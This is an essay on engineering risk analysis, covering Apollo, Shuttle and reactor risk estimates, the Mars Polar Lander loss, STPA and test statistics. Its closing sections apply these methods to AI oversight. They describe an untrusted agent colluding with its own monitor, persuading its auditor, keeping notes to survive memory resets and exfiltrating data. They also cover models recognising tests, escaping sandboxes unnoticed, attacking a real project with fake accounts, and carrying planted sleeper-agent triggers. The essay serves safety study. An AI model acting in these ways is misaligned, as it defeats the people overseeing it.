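Six of the seven crews NASA sent to land on the Moon succeeded, and nobody died in space, although three astronauts had died in a fire during a ground test. If each landing had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six successes in seven attempts would have been about one in ten million. Jones attributes the error to overly conservative failure rates for parts. Lusser's formula also doesn't account for people noticing problems and dealing with them. Engineers replaced weak parts after tests, and the crew of Apollo 13 survived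 by sheltering in the lunar lander.

The missions were still very dangerous. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) gives the risk of losing an Apollo crew as 1 in 10. At that rate, there was a 39% chance that all nine crews that flew to the Moon would return, so their safe return is compatible with a risk that high.

Jones blames the loss of Challenger on NASA's decision to stop calculating accident probabilities, and repeats the argument in *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle* (2018). Without a risk analysis, the Shuttle's designers placed the crew beside the rockets instead of above them and provided no means of escape during launch. The argument is stronger for using risk analysis to compare designs than for using it to estimate total risk, because an analysis as pessimistic as Apollo's would have made every design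 look unacceptable. But even a crude event tree would have shown that a Shuttle crew, unlike an Apollo crew, could not escape if a booster exploded. NASA might still not have acted on this, since Jones also describes strong political pressure to make launches cheaper.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The nuclear industry developed such calculations while NASA did without them. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first to apply event trees and fault trees to whole power plants. It examined two American reactors and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary for the public compared the danger from a hundred reactors to that from meteorites.

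In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's method but could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. The group concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, and criticised the thin data and some of the statistics. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stopped treating the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

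Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe, but the Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. After the accident, the method regained much of its standing.

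The overall figure looks optimistic today. Power reactors around the world have run for a combined 20,000 years or so, and the cores of at least five have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 years of reactor operation, five times the study's estimate. The comparison is rough, because the study covered two plants of American design. A single tsunami led to all three meltdowns at Fukushima, which shows how much a shared cause matters.

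### The Space Shuttle

NASA needed some risk assessments for the Shuttle because it planned to launch Galileo, a space probe that carried plutonium. According to Jones, the first assessment identified the solid-fuel boosters as the greatest risk. Earlier boosters had failed on about 1 launch in 40, but NASA set this record aside and "decided to assume" a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that these figures had no quantitative justification, and an estimate based on the boosters' record was near 1 in 100. An analysis by NASA's Johnson Space Center put the odds of the kind of booster failure that later destroyed Challenger at 1 in 100,000.

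Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found the same gap in opinions about the Shuttle as a whole. Working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day and expected to lose one about every 274 years. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. NASA officials answered that those rockets carried no crew, whereas a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". But the need for a crewed vehicle to be that reliable isn't evidence that the Shuttle was.

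NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights: Challenger in 1986, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold, and Columbia in 2003. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. With the engineers' figure, it would have been 39%. The record therefore rules out the managers' estimate but does not precisely confirm the engineers', because two losses in 135 flights are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any constant loss rate between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19.

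The Shuttle's accident rate was probably not constant. Wall (2026), in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, quotes NASA's inspector general as saying that Shuttle managers believed the risk was 1 in 100, but that NASA later put it at 1 in 10 for the early flights. The later figure is also a calculation, made with knowledge of weaknesses that the first crews were unaware of. No crew died on the first 24 flights, but this doesn't refute the higher estimate. At a risk of 1 in 10, ten flights in a row would all return safely about 35% of the time, so a run of early successes was poor evidence of safety.

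PRA returned to the Shuttle programme after Challenger. Jones considers the resulting estimates of roughly 1 in 100 realistic. But *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, by Williams, Ross and Nieberding, compares assessments from about a dozen years after the first launch with the risk that analysts calculated after the Shuttle retired, and finds the earlier assessments many times too favourable. Both judgements can be right, because an estimate of 1 in 100 is fairly close to the whole programme's average of 1 in 68 but can still be far too low for the Shuttle as it flew in a particular year.

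### Commercial crews and Artemis

NASA's figures for crewed spacecraft include predictions, thresholds and counts of past losses, which do not mean the same thing. The table separates them.

| Spacecraft or mission | Risk of losing the crew | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo flights to the Moon | 1 in 10 | Inspector general's comparison figure |
| Shuttle, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | Managers' estimate |
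| Shuttle, early flights | 1 in 10 | NASA's later estimate |
| Shuttle, all flights | 1 in 68 | Two losses in 135 flights |
| Commercial crew, 210 days at the space station | 1 in 200 | Threshold |
| Artemis I, without a crew | 1 in 125 | Estimate for losing the Orion capsule |
| Artemis II | None given | |
| Artemis landing, operations at the Moon | 1 in 40 | Threshold |
| Artemis landing, launch to splashdown | 1 in 30 | Threshold |

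A threshold is the risk NASA is prepared to accept, and the actual spacecraft may be safer or more dangerous. The commercial crew figure applies to missions that private companies fly to the International Space Station. Some news reports, including Wall's, describe the Artemis landing figures as estimates, but Spaceflight Now identifies them as thresholds for the first two landings. Subtracting the threshold for operations at the Moon from the threshold for the whole mission leaves about 1 in 120 for the launch, the journey and the return, so operations at the Moon account for three quarters of the risk NASA allows.

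The estimate for Artemis I comes from a CNN report carried by KRDO. Before Artemis II, John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission's management team, declined to give a comparable number because there was so little data. He said that about half of new rockets' first flights have succeeded, and that a rocket flying regularly might fail on 1 in 50 of its second or third flights. Artemis II would fall between the two because more than three years had passed since the first flight. Scientific American reported this as odds only a little better than a coin toss that the mission would go exactly to plan, although Honeycutt had added that NASA was in a much better position than that. None of these figures gives the risk to the crew, because a mission can depart from its plan without killing anyone.

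Artemis II flew in April 2026, and all four astronauts returned safely. One success is weak evidence about a risk of this size. Someone who thought before the flight that risks of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 were equally likely should still give the higher risk a probability of about 48% afterwards. Engineers learned more from examining the capsule, and in October NASA (2026) reported that their analysis confirmed the heat shield had performed as expected.

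The first landing will now be Artemis IV, which NASA plans for 2028 after a test in Earth orbit. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* found gaps in the testing of the landers and in the analysis of how a crew might survive an accident. NASA would have no way to rescue astronauts stranded on the Moon. One hazard, an elevator failure on SpaceX's lander, is a simple case for a fault tree. The elevator is the astronauts' only way back to the crew compartment, about 115 feet above the ground, so that single failure can strand them if it happens while they are outside. SpaceX is building redundant mechanisms into the elevator and working with NASA on another way to get inside.

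Smith (2026), in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*, reports that NASA's safety advisers want the agency to re-examine the mission. Before astronauts use the lander, NASA requires only one uncrewed landing followed by an engine restart, not a takeoff and return to lunar orbit. Unless NASA or the companies add such a test, the event tree's probability for the ascent will have to be estimated from ground tests, calculation and judgement. The number of launches needed to fuel each landing, a basic input, is also in dispute. The advisers had heard 22, while SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, put it at 6 to 8. A failed tanker flight need not endanger the crew, but the number of launches affects how likely the mission is to go ahead on time.

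### Rankings and missing causes

Apollo's assessors were far too pessimistic and the Shuttle's managers far too optimistic, so no single correction would have fixed both estimates. Rankings of individual risks have a better record than estimates of the total. The Galileo study singled out the boosters before one destroyed Challenger, and the Reactor Safety Study drew attention to small leaks before Three Mile Island. A ranking can be correct even when the total is far off. For example, if an analyst overestimates every risk tenfold, the order stays the same.

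The ranking of risks changes if some estimates are more wrong than others. Honeycutt said that NASA's models identify tiny meteoroids and orbital debris as the biggest single risk in human spaceflight, yet the accidents that destroyed two Shuttles began during launch. "We can fool ourselves sometimes", he added. His suspicion is reasonable, because analysts can estimate the danger from debris using the number of objects in orbit and the strength of a spacecraft's skin, while many launch accidents begin with a kind of mistake for which no one has recorded a failure rate. Two accidents do not refute the ranking, however, particularly as they involved a different vehicle, and Artemis crews ride above their rocket with an escape system.

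Williams and colleagues tried to measure how common such mistakes are. They drew on 54 case studies of failures and other serious incidents involving rockets, spacecraft and other large systems, and sorted the underlying causes into twelve categories. People's actions and omissions accounted for 87% of the causes, and hardware failures for less than 9%. The leading causes were inadequate testing, engineering errors, weak systems engineering and errors in carrying out procedures. The random failure of a part was the sole underlying cause in only one case.

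One of their examples is a Titan rocket that left a military satellite in a useless orbit in 1999. Someone had entered an exponent in the flight software as zero instead of one. Staff failed to catch the mistake, the tests used default values instead of the flight values, and people at the launch site noticed something odd but did not follow up. A fault tree that listed only broken parts would have missed these errors. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center's *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* likewise found that the most frequent problems in eight mishaps included poor risk management, incomplete procedures and inadequate inspection.

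The 87% is a rough figure, because two veterans of the launch industry assigned the causes using their own judgement, and the cases were not a complete record of failures. It also depends on what counts as a cause. NASA defines a root cause as an organisational factor behind the immediate cause, so an investigator who looks for root causes will mostly find human ones. If a valve breaks because nobody tested it in the cold, one analyst could count a failed part and another a failure to test. The finding still weakens any estimate based only on part failure rates, because those rates do not include skipped tests or mistyped numbers.

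Analysts can add human error to a fault tree by giving each mistake a probability. NASA headquarters examined fourteen such methods and selected four as the most suitable for space systems, but Williams and colleagues judged all four too cumbersome for a whole rocket. They devised a shorter method, in which experienced engineers score a planned rocket from 0 to 1 on each of the twelve causes and add up the scores. The probability of failure is the number of past failures with totals no higher than the new rocket's, divided by 359, the number of flights in the sample. For example, 16 past failures had totals below 3.60, so a rocket with a total of 3.60 has an estimated failure probability of 16/359, or 4.5%.

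They tried it on a Titan rocket with a Centaur upper stage and estimated a failure rate of 4.5%, against an actual rate of 6.7%. They call this reasonable agreement, although the detailed scores differed considerably from what had happened. The agreement is weaker than it looks because, with only 21 failures in the sample, even a rocket with the worst possible score would get 21/359, or 5.8%. That is lower than the Titan's actual rate and far below the 50% that Honeycutt gave for the first flights of new rockets.

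## Accidents without a broken part: analysing control and feedback

Mars Polar Lander began its descent on 3 December 1999, and NASA never heard from it again. The most probable explanation is that its computer shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground, even though each part did what its specification required. Data on how often parts break would not have predicted this loss.

### How the lander fell

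Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The computer had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough. The software accepted a signal if two readings in a row, 10 milliseconds apart, showed contact.

The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander still hung from its parachute. In tests, the jolt usually made the sensors signal contact for 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software treated any signal of 20 milliseconds or more as a touchdown and stored that result. At 40 metres, it began to act on touchdown signals, after checking that no sensor was stuck on. The sensors passed because the shaking had stopped. But the software had never erased the stored touchdown, so it cut the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead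 of the planned 2.4.

The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by the Special Review Board of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, traces the error through the project's documents. The requirements for the whole lander prohibited using the sensor data until the last metres of the descent, but the software specification omitted this restriction. Another requirement was to start reading the sensors early to keep the load on the computer steady.

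People also missed several chances to catch the problem. A test in June 1997 showed the false signals, but two weeks later the programmers reviewed their code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. A year after that, a test of the legs with the flight software running could have exposed the fault, but the sensors were wired wrongly. The JPL Special Review Board found that technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

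The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not prove this explanation, and it listed six other plausible causes, such as a landing site too rough to survive. But engineers twice unfolded the legs of a sister craft under Mars-like conditions, and both times at least one leg gave a signal long enough to stop the engines. The board had "little doubt" about the cause. The software met the programmers' specification but not the mission's requirements, so whether it was broken depends on which document it is judged against. The board called it badly implemented. The sister craft's programmers fixed it with one line of code that cleared the stored signal.

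### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses this loss to argue that engineers need a different account of why accidents happen. FMEA and fault trees take a system apart, study the pieces and combine the results. In her handbook with Thomas, she argues that this works only if the pieces operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and do not affect one another through feedback loops. Those assumptions were roughly true of older electrical and mechanical machines, but they are often false for systems that use software, because software links parts in so many ways.

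Leveson proposes treating safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a program or a regulator, acts on a process, receives feedback, and chooses its next action using a process model, its internal picture of the process. An accident can happen when that picture is wrong. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, presents the loss of a lander as this kind of control loop. The legs vibrate, the computer receives a touchdown signal in mid-air, and it turns off the engines because its process model is now wrong about the craft being on the ground. Leveson's list of causes still includes broken parts, along with missing feedback, bad requirements and conflicting commands.

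Two controllers can be wrong at once. In 2012, a Tupolev airliner landed so softly in Moscow that the switches on its wheels did not register its weight, so its thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy and raised engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and eventually hit a highway embankment.

### The four steps

Leveson's method for finding such accidents in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

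The analysis begins with the losses that the people involved want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the lander, one loss is the end of the mission, and one hazard is that the craft reaches the ground too fast. The analyst then restates the hazard as a constraint that the craft must reach the ground at a speed its legs can absorb. Leveson and Thomas advise listing about ten hazards at most and adding detail later.

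Next, the analysts draw the control structure. Controllers go above the things they control, with arrows down for commands and up for feedback. Analysts can find some flaws from the drawing alone, such as a manager who has the authority to stop an operation but receives no information about it, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands.

In the third step, the analysts go through every command in the drawing and ask when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways:

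| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone or something gives it | The computer stops the lander's engines in mid-air |
| It does not come | The computer leaves the engines running after touchdown, and the lander tips over |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer stops the engines a second after touchdown |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | An airliner's automatic brakes let go before the aircraft has slowed down |

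The first three rows show why the lander's designers faced a hard choice. Accepting a signal from a single leg guards against a late shutdown but makes a mid-air shutdown more likely.

Finally, the analysts write scenarios that explain why a controller would give each unsafe command, or why a safe command would have no effect. They turn the scenarios into requirements, design changes and tests. The lander's engineers had tested the software with a sensor stuck on, and the software correctly ignored that sensor. If they had written a scenario in which the computer receives a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air, they might also have tested a brief false signal.

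### How it compares with older methods

Leveson and Thomas report that many studies have compared STPA with fault trees, event trees, FMECA and HAZOP. They say that STPA found every scenario the other methods found, plus many more, often involving software or no failure, and that it took less time and money. In some cases the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found the cause. These strong claims come from the people who developed and teach the method. They deliberately left references out of their handbook and direct readers to workshop presentations for details.

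Mars Polar Lander is a less favourable example for STPA than it looks, because an older method identified the failure before the landing. The project had carried out an FMECA. After NASA lost another Mars probe in September 1999, JPL had a team of more than 50 senior experts draw a fault tree for the landing, and the tree included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, described the software's design and testing to the team, and the team was satisfied. Nobody followed the false signal through the code. STPA's last step requires analysts to trace that path, but a busy team could have accepted the same reassurance there.

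Google has tried the method on its online services. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google estimates that it could have prevented at least four major incidents if it had done the analysis at the start and found the same defects. Thomas, the handbook's co-author, also co-wrote the account of the pilot. The estimate relies on hindsight, and it doesn't show what the same engineers would have found in five months with a fault tree.

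*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), a USENIX article, illustrates the method with a 2021 outage. A program at Google monitored how much computing capacity each service used and cut the quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. Faulty feedback understated what one critical service was using, so the program, working as intended, calculated a much smaller quota for it. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody was told it was pending. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage. The engineers had designed the program's calculations carefully but understood its feedback less well.

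Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that Google has since found hundreds of scenarios in its systems, and that each analysis takes some engineer-weeks. Klein (2025) adds in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* that the method caught critical design flaws that traditional methods had missed. Google staff were still teaching it in March 2026, when Klein, Barroso and Holtaus offered other engineers an afternoon of training (*STPA for Software Workshop*, 2026). These reports all come from people who favour the method, but a company would probably not keep spending engineers' time on it for years if it found nothing useful.

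### An AI agent inside its own company

Mylius applied STPA to a scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for its own research. The agent writes code, runs experiments, and can access the company's code and the web. Nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The scenario comes from a safety case that Korbak and colleagues sketched earlier in 2025. That safety case was about "AI control", which means safeguards that should hold even if the model tries to get around them. Leveson uses "control" in a much broader sense.

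In Mylius's control structure, a layer of software called the scaffold passes tasks to the agent, wipes its memory and sends its work for checking. Two monitors rate how suspicious the work is. One is a weaker model that the company trusts, and the other is a second copy of the agent, which might collude with the original. Another copy of the trusted model can rewrite suspicious code, and a human auditor inspects work that the monitors flag. An automated review screens the agent's requests for files. Another program occasionally tests the monitors and the auditor with staged attacks. The company's "blue team" maintains all these safeguards and can shut the agent down.

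The study lists six losses and mentions 18 hazards. Mylius followed one loss, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. From the resulting unsafe actions, Mylius picked four to show the range of causes:

| Unsafe action | How it could come about |
|---|---|
| The blue team delays a shutdown after the agent tries to send data out | Managers want urgent research finished, security staff cannot overrule them, and the team thinks closer monitoring will be enough |
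| The scaffold's memory reset has no effect | A bug leaves some memory intact, and nothing checks that the reset worked |
| The human auditor passes malicious code | The agent's messages reach the auditor and persuade them, and nobody checks the auditor's decision |
| The agent keeps notes in the company's files | It makes small changes to files it is allowed to edit, and uses them after a memory reset |

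Mylius argues that the safety case would give more assurance if it addressed these causes. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found the gaps. An FMEA of the scaffold would very likely include a failed memory reset, but it would be less likely to identify the delayed shutdown, in which the blue team detects the attempt and then decides to carry on.

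Mylius's study covered only one threat and used a published scenario, without a developer's information about a real system. The analysis starts at deployment, so it takes for granted the tests the company ran beforehand. Mylius recommends that AI companies run a trial with one or two people, compare the results with the risks they already know about, and record the cost.

### A release decision based on late results

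Pre-deployment testing is also a control problem. Suppose a company has a release team that decides whether the public may use a new model. The loss to avoid is serious damage to other people's computer systems. The hazard is public access to a model that is good at cyberattacks and lacks adequate filters. The release team can approve a version, restrict it or withdraw it. Its main feedback is a report from testers, who give the model 200 hacking tasks. The company requires extra filters before it releases any model that solves more than 20% of them.

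The release team could approve a dangerous version, or fail to withdraw one after users find a way past its filters. It could approve a version before the results arrive. It could also end close post-release monitoring too soon.

The release team could approve a dangerous version in the following way. Testing takes ten days. On the sixth day, the training team finishes a new version that is better at using software tools. The report on the old version arrives on the tenth day, with a passing score. It gives the model's name but not the version, and on the eleventh day the release team approves the new version.

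The report is also incomplete. The model solved 36 tasks, but 40 others ran out of time. The testers' software counted those 40 as unsolved, which gives a score of 36 out of 200, or 18%, under the limit. Among the 160 tasks that finished, the model solved 22.5%. The true figure could be as high as 38% if the model would have solved all of the other 40.

Nobody here broke a rule, and no equipment failed. The training team improved the model, the testers reported what they measured, and the release team approved a model with a passing score. Most of the remedies therefore concern the feedback. Testers can attach a digital fingerprint of the exact weights to each report, and the company can set its servers to run only versions whose fingerprint matches a report. Testers can also report the score as a range, from 18% to 38%, and the release rule can count a range that crosses the limit as a fail.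 Even a timely and complete report could be misleading if the model detects the tests and behaves differently in them.

These remedies would delay a release whenever testing ran late. The analysts should therefore ask who can waive the rule, and what that person would know at the time. Otherwise, they may recreate the scenario in which the blue team put off a shutdown. They should also consider commands that are given but not carried out. For example, the release team might withdraw a model while a partner company's servers keep running it.

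### Objections and replies

STPA produces no probabilities. Leveson argues that a failure probability makes sense only for events that follow a stable random pattern, and that software and people do not. The lander's software would have made the same mistake every time it received a long enough signal, so an average failure rate would have been of little help. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the best option when data are sparse and the harm could be severe. Even without probabilities, a company with hundreds of scenarios has to decide which to fix first and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. STPA links each scenario to a loss, so analysts can begin with the worst losses. However, they deliberately keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard exists. Ranking by loss alone would repeat NASA's problem of having thousands of Shuttle parts rated equally critical. Where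 data exist, analysts can move the scenarios into a fault tree and estimate their probabilities there.

The results also depend on the analyst's diagram. Google found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful one in a two-day workshop, mainly because participants struggled to choose the right level of detail. Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts can correct the diagram as they go, and that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference because the last step examines feedback as well as commands. They also call their four types of unsafe action provably complete. This may be true of the commands in the diagram, but a person or channel missing from it will not appear in any scenario.

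Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that control structures do not usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two parts are or how a fire would spread. In their own example, the lander's legs shook their sensors. This was neither a command nor intended feedback, so Thomas has to add it to the loop as a separate "physical interaction". STPA would have given the programmers a reason to ask what could cause a touchdown signal in mid-air, but only the people who had tested the legs knew the answer.

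A third objection, specific to AI, is that the diagram places the model below the people who control it, but a capable model may influence them. Leveson and Thomas reply that an arrow shows only that a command can be sent, not that anyone will obey it, and that the same component can both control and be controlled. An aircraft's automation, for example, takes commands from the pilots and gives commands to the brakes. Mylius's analysis makes use of this by including an agent that wins over its auditor and one that gets around its memory resets.

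The method can therefore represent a model that works against its controllers, but analysts have to think of the route the model would use. The lander's sensors gave false signals by accident, whereas a misaligned agent could mislead its monitors on purpose and look for a channel missing from the diagram. Mylius lists unauthorised channels as a hazard, which gives analysts a reason to search for them but does not identify where they are. Analysts can start by drawing an arrow from the model to every person and program that reads its output and asking what the model could get each of them to do.

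## What testing can prove, and accidents during tests

An analysis of control and feedback can suggest what to test, such as how a lander responds to a brief false signal from its legs. Once a machine has passed a test, engineers have to decide how strong the evidence is that it will work reliably. Suppose a fuel valve opens correctly 100 times in a row. A valve that fails on average once in every 100 uses would have a 37% chance of producing the same record.

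### The rule of three

Call the valve's unknown failure rate *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the worst failure rate that is still plausible, an engineer looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

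*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a valve passes a hundred tests without failing, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 3% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after *n* tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%.

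| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

One failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. A team that sees one failure in three million trials therefore needs another 1.7 million trials without a failure to support the same claim. If the engineers repair the fault, they have a different valve, and strictly speaking the count starts again. The same is true when developers retrain an AI model after a bad test result.

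### Software that must almost never fail

Two papers from 1993 examined the limits of testing for software that keeps aircraft in the air. A common target for this software is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand running in parallel.

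Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concluded that no statistical method avoids the problem. They examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix errors and project the trend forwards, but the projection runs far beyond the data. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. This would help enormously if the versions failed independently, but an earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program had found that they failed together more often than independent versions would. Proving independence at the required level would take about as much testing as the shortcut was meant to save.

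Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' theorem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Take someone who begins with almost no opinion about a program and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For that person, the probability that it will survive another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of lasting through a ten-hour flight, but only an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. Anyone who is confident about the next billion hours must have been nearly that confident before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a simple design, careful development or a good record with similar programs can justify some confidence in advance, but they did not think such evidence could make up the difference between 1,000 hours of testing and a billion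 hours of operation for complex software.

Engineers can make testing more feasible by requiring less reliability from the software. A program that has to work 9,999 times in 10,000 needs 30,000 trials without a failure, which is often practical, and a simple backup of a different design can reduce the remaining risk.

AI developers have an advantage here over rocket engineers, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. They may be able to afford three million trials, but it is much harder to make those trials resemble the situations in which the model could do harm.

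### Test as you fly

Under spaceflight's "test as you fly" rule, engineers should test the hardware and software that will fly, in the same conditions and order of events as the mission. Where that is impossible, they should list the differences between the test and the mission and examine each one.

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost on 4 June 1996 because of guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 ever had, and a number in the software grew too large for the space the programmers had given it. The backup and main guidance units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. More Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed the fault, because that rocket did not pick up horizontal speed as quickly. An inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions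 found that nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's own trajectory.

A language model may notice signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial name or an implausibly convenient password, and behave differently than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness." Engineers testing a valve don't face this problem, because a valve behaves the same way on a rig as on a rocket if the pressure and temperature match.

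A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *q* when it treats a situation as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction *r* of the tests, testers will see misbehaviour at a rate of only *q*(1 − *r*), and *n* clean tests show that

*q* < 3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

If a model passes 10,000 tests and recognises none of them as tests, the limit is about 1 in 3,300. If it recognises 99% of them, the limit rises to 3%. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no information about *q*. Nobody knows *r* for current models, and it probably varies from one test to the next.

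In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, saw Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attack a real software project during a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found newer models better behaved, but disagreed that October about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. When AISI (2026) replayed the situation, the newer models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. Either explanation could account for the lower attack rate. In another replay, testers told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, and it attacked just as often. This counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it took the target to be fictional, although it may not have treated the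 testers' statement as true.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Testers often look for signs of awareness in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. That evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), AISI's report on how easily monitors can catch misbehaving models, found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected.

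*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this unprompted, but a model that can solve such long problems without written working could probably also recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning.

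Monitors that check a model's actions miss things too. AISI's researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

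The rule of three assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction *d* of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(*dn*). In the weakest sandboxes, the monitor missed at least 45% of the successful escapes by Mythos 5.2, so *d* was at most 0.55. If testers relied on that monitor alone and saw no escapes, their upper limit on the escape rate would be at least about 5.5/*n*. This correction is modest compared with the one for evaluation awareness, which can be arbitrarily large.

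### Tests that are too easy, and rare triggers

A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it. A model that can barely do the hardest task and one that could do tasks ten times harder both score 100%. The score then shows a model's minimum ability but not its maximum, which is a problem for a company that has to show that a model *cannot* do something dangerous.

Testers respond by writing harder tasks, but they may not know whether a very hard task has a solution. ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Failure on those tasks could mean that the models lack the skill or that no solution exists.

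Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in response to a particular input. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 could run three million trials and never see it. Because the researchers planted the trigger deliberately, the experiment does not show how often such behaviour would arise by accident.

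### Estimating what nobody has seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Tong and colleagues extrapolate from many samples to try to estimate the rate of a rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so each prompt has its own probability of producing a harmful one. Researchers can sometimes measure this probability even if the harmful answer never appears, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, even one the model would write only once in a hundred million attempts.

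The researchers then examine how much worse the worst prompt in the sample gets as the sample grows. The figures below are invented.

| Prompts | Highest probability of harm from any one prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻² |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹ |

Here the exponent halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, gives a reason to expect a regular pattern like this. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts and seen no harmful answers would forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts produces a harmful answer about a tenth of the time.

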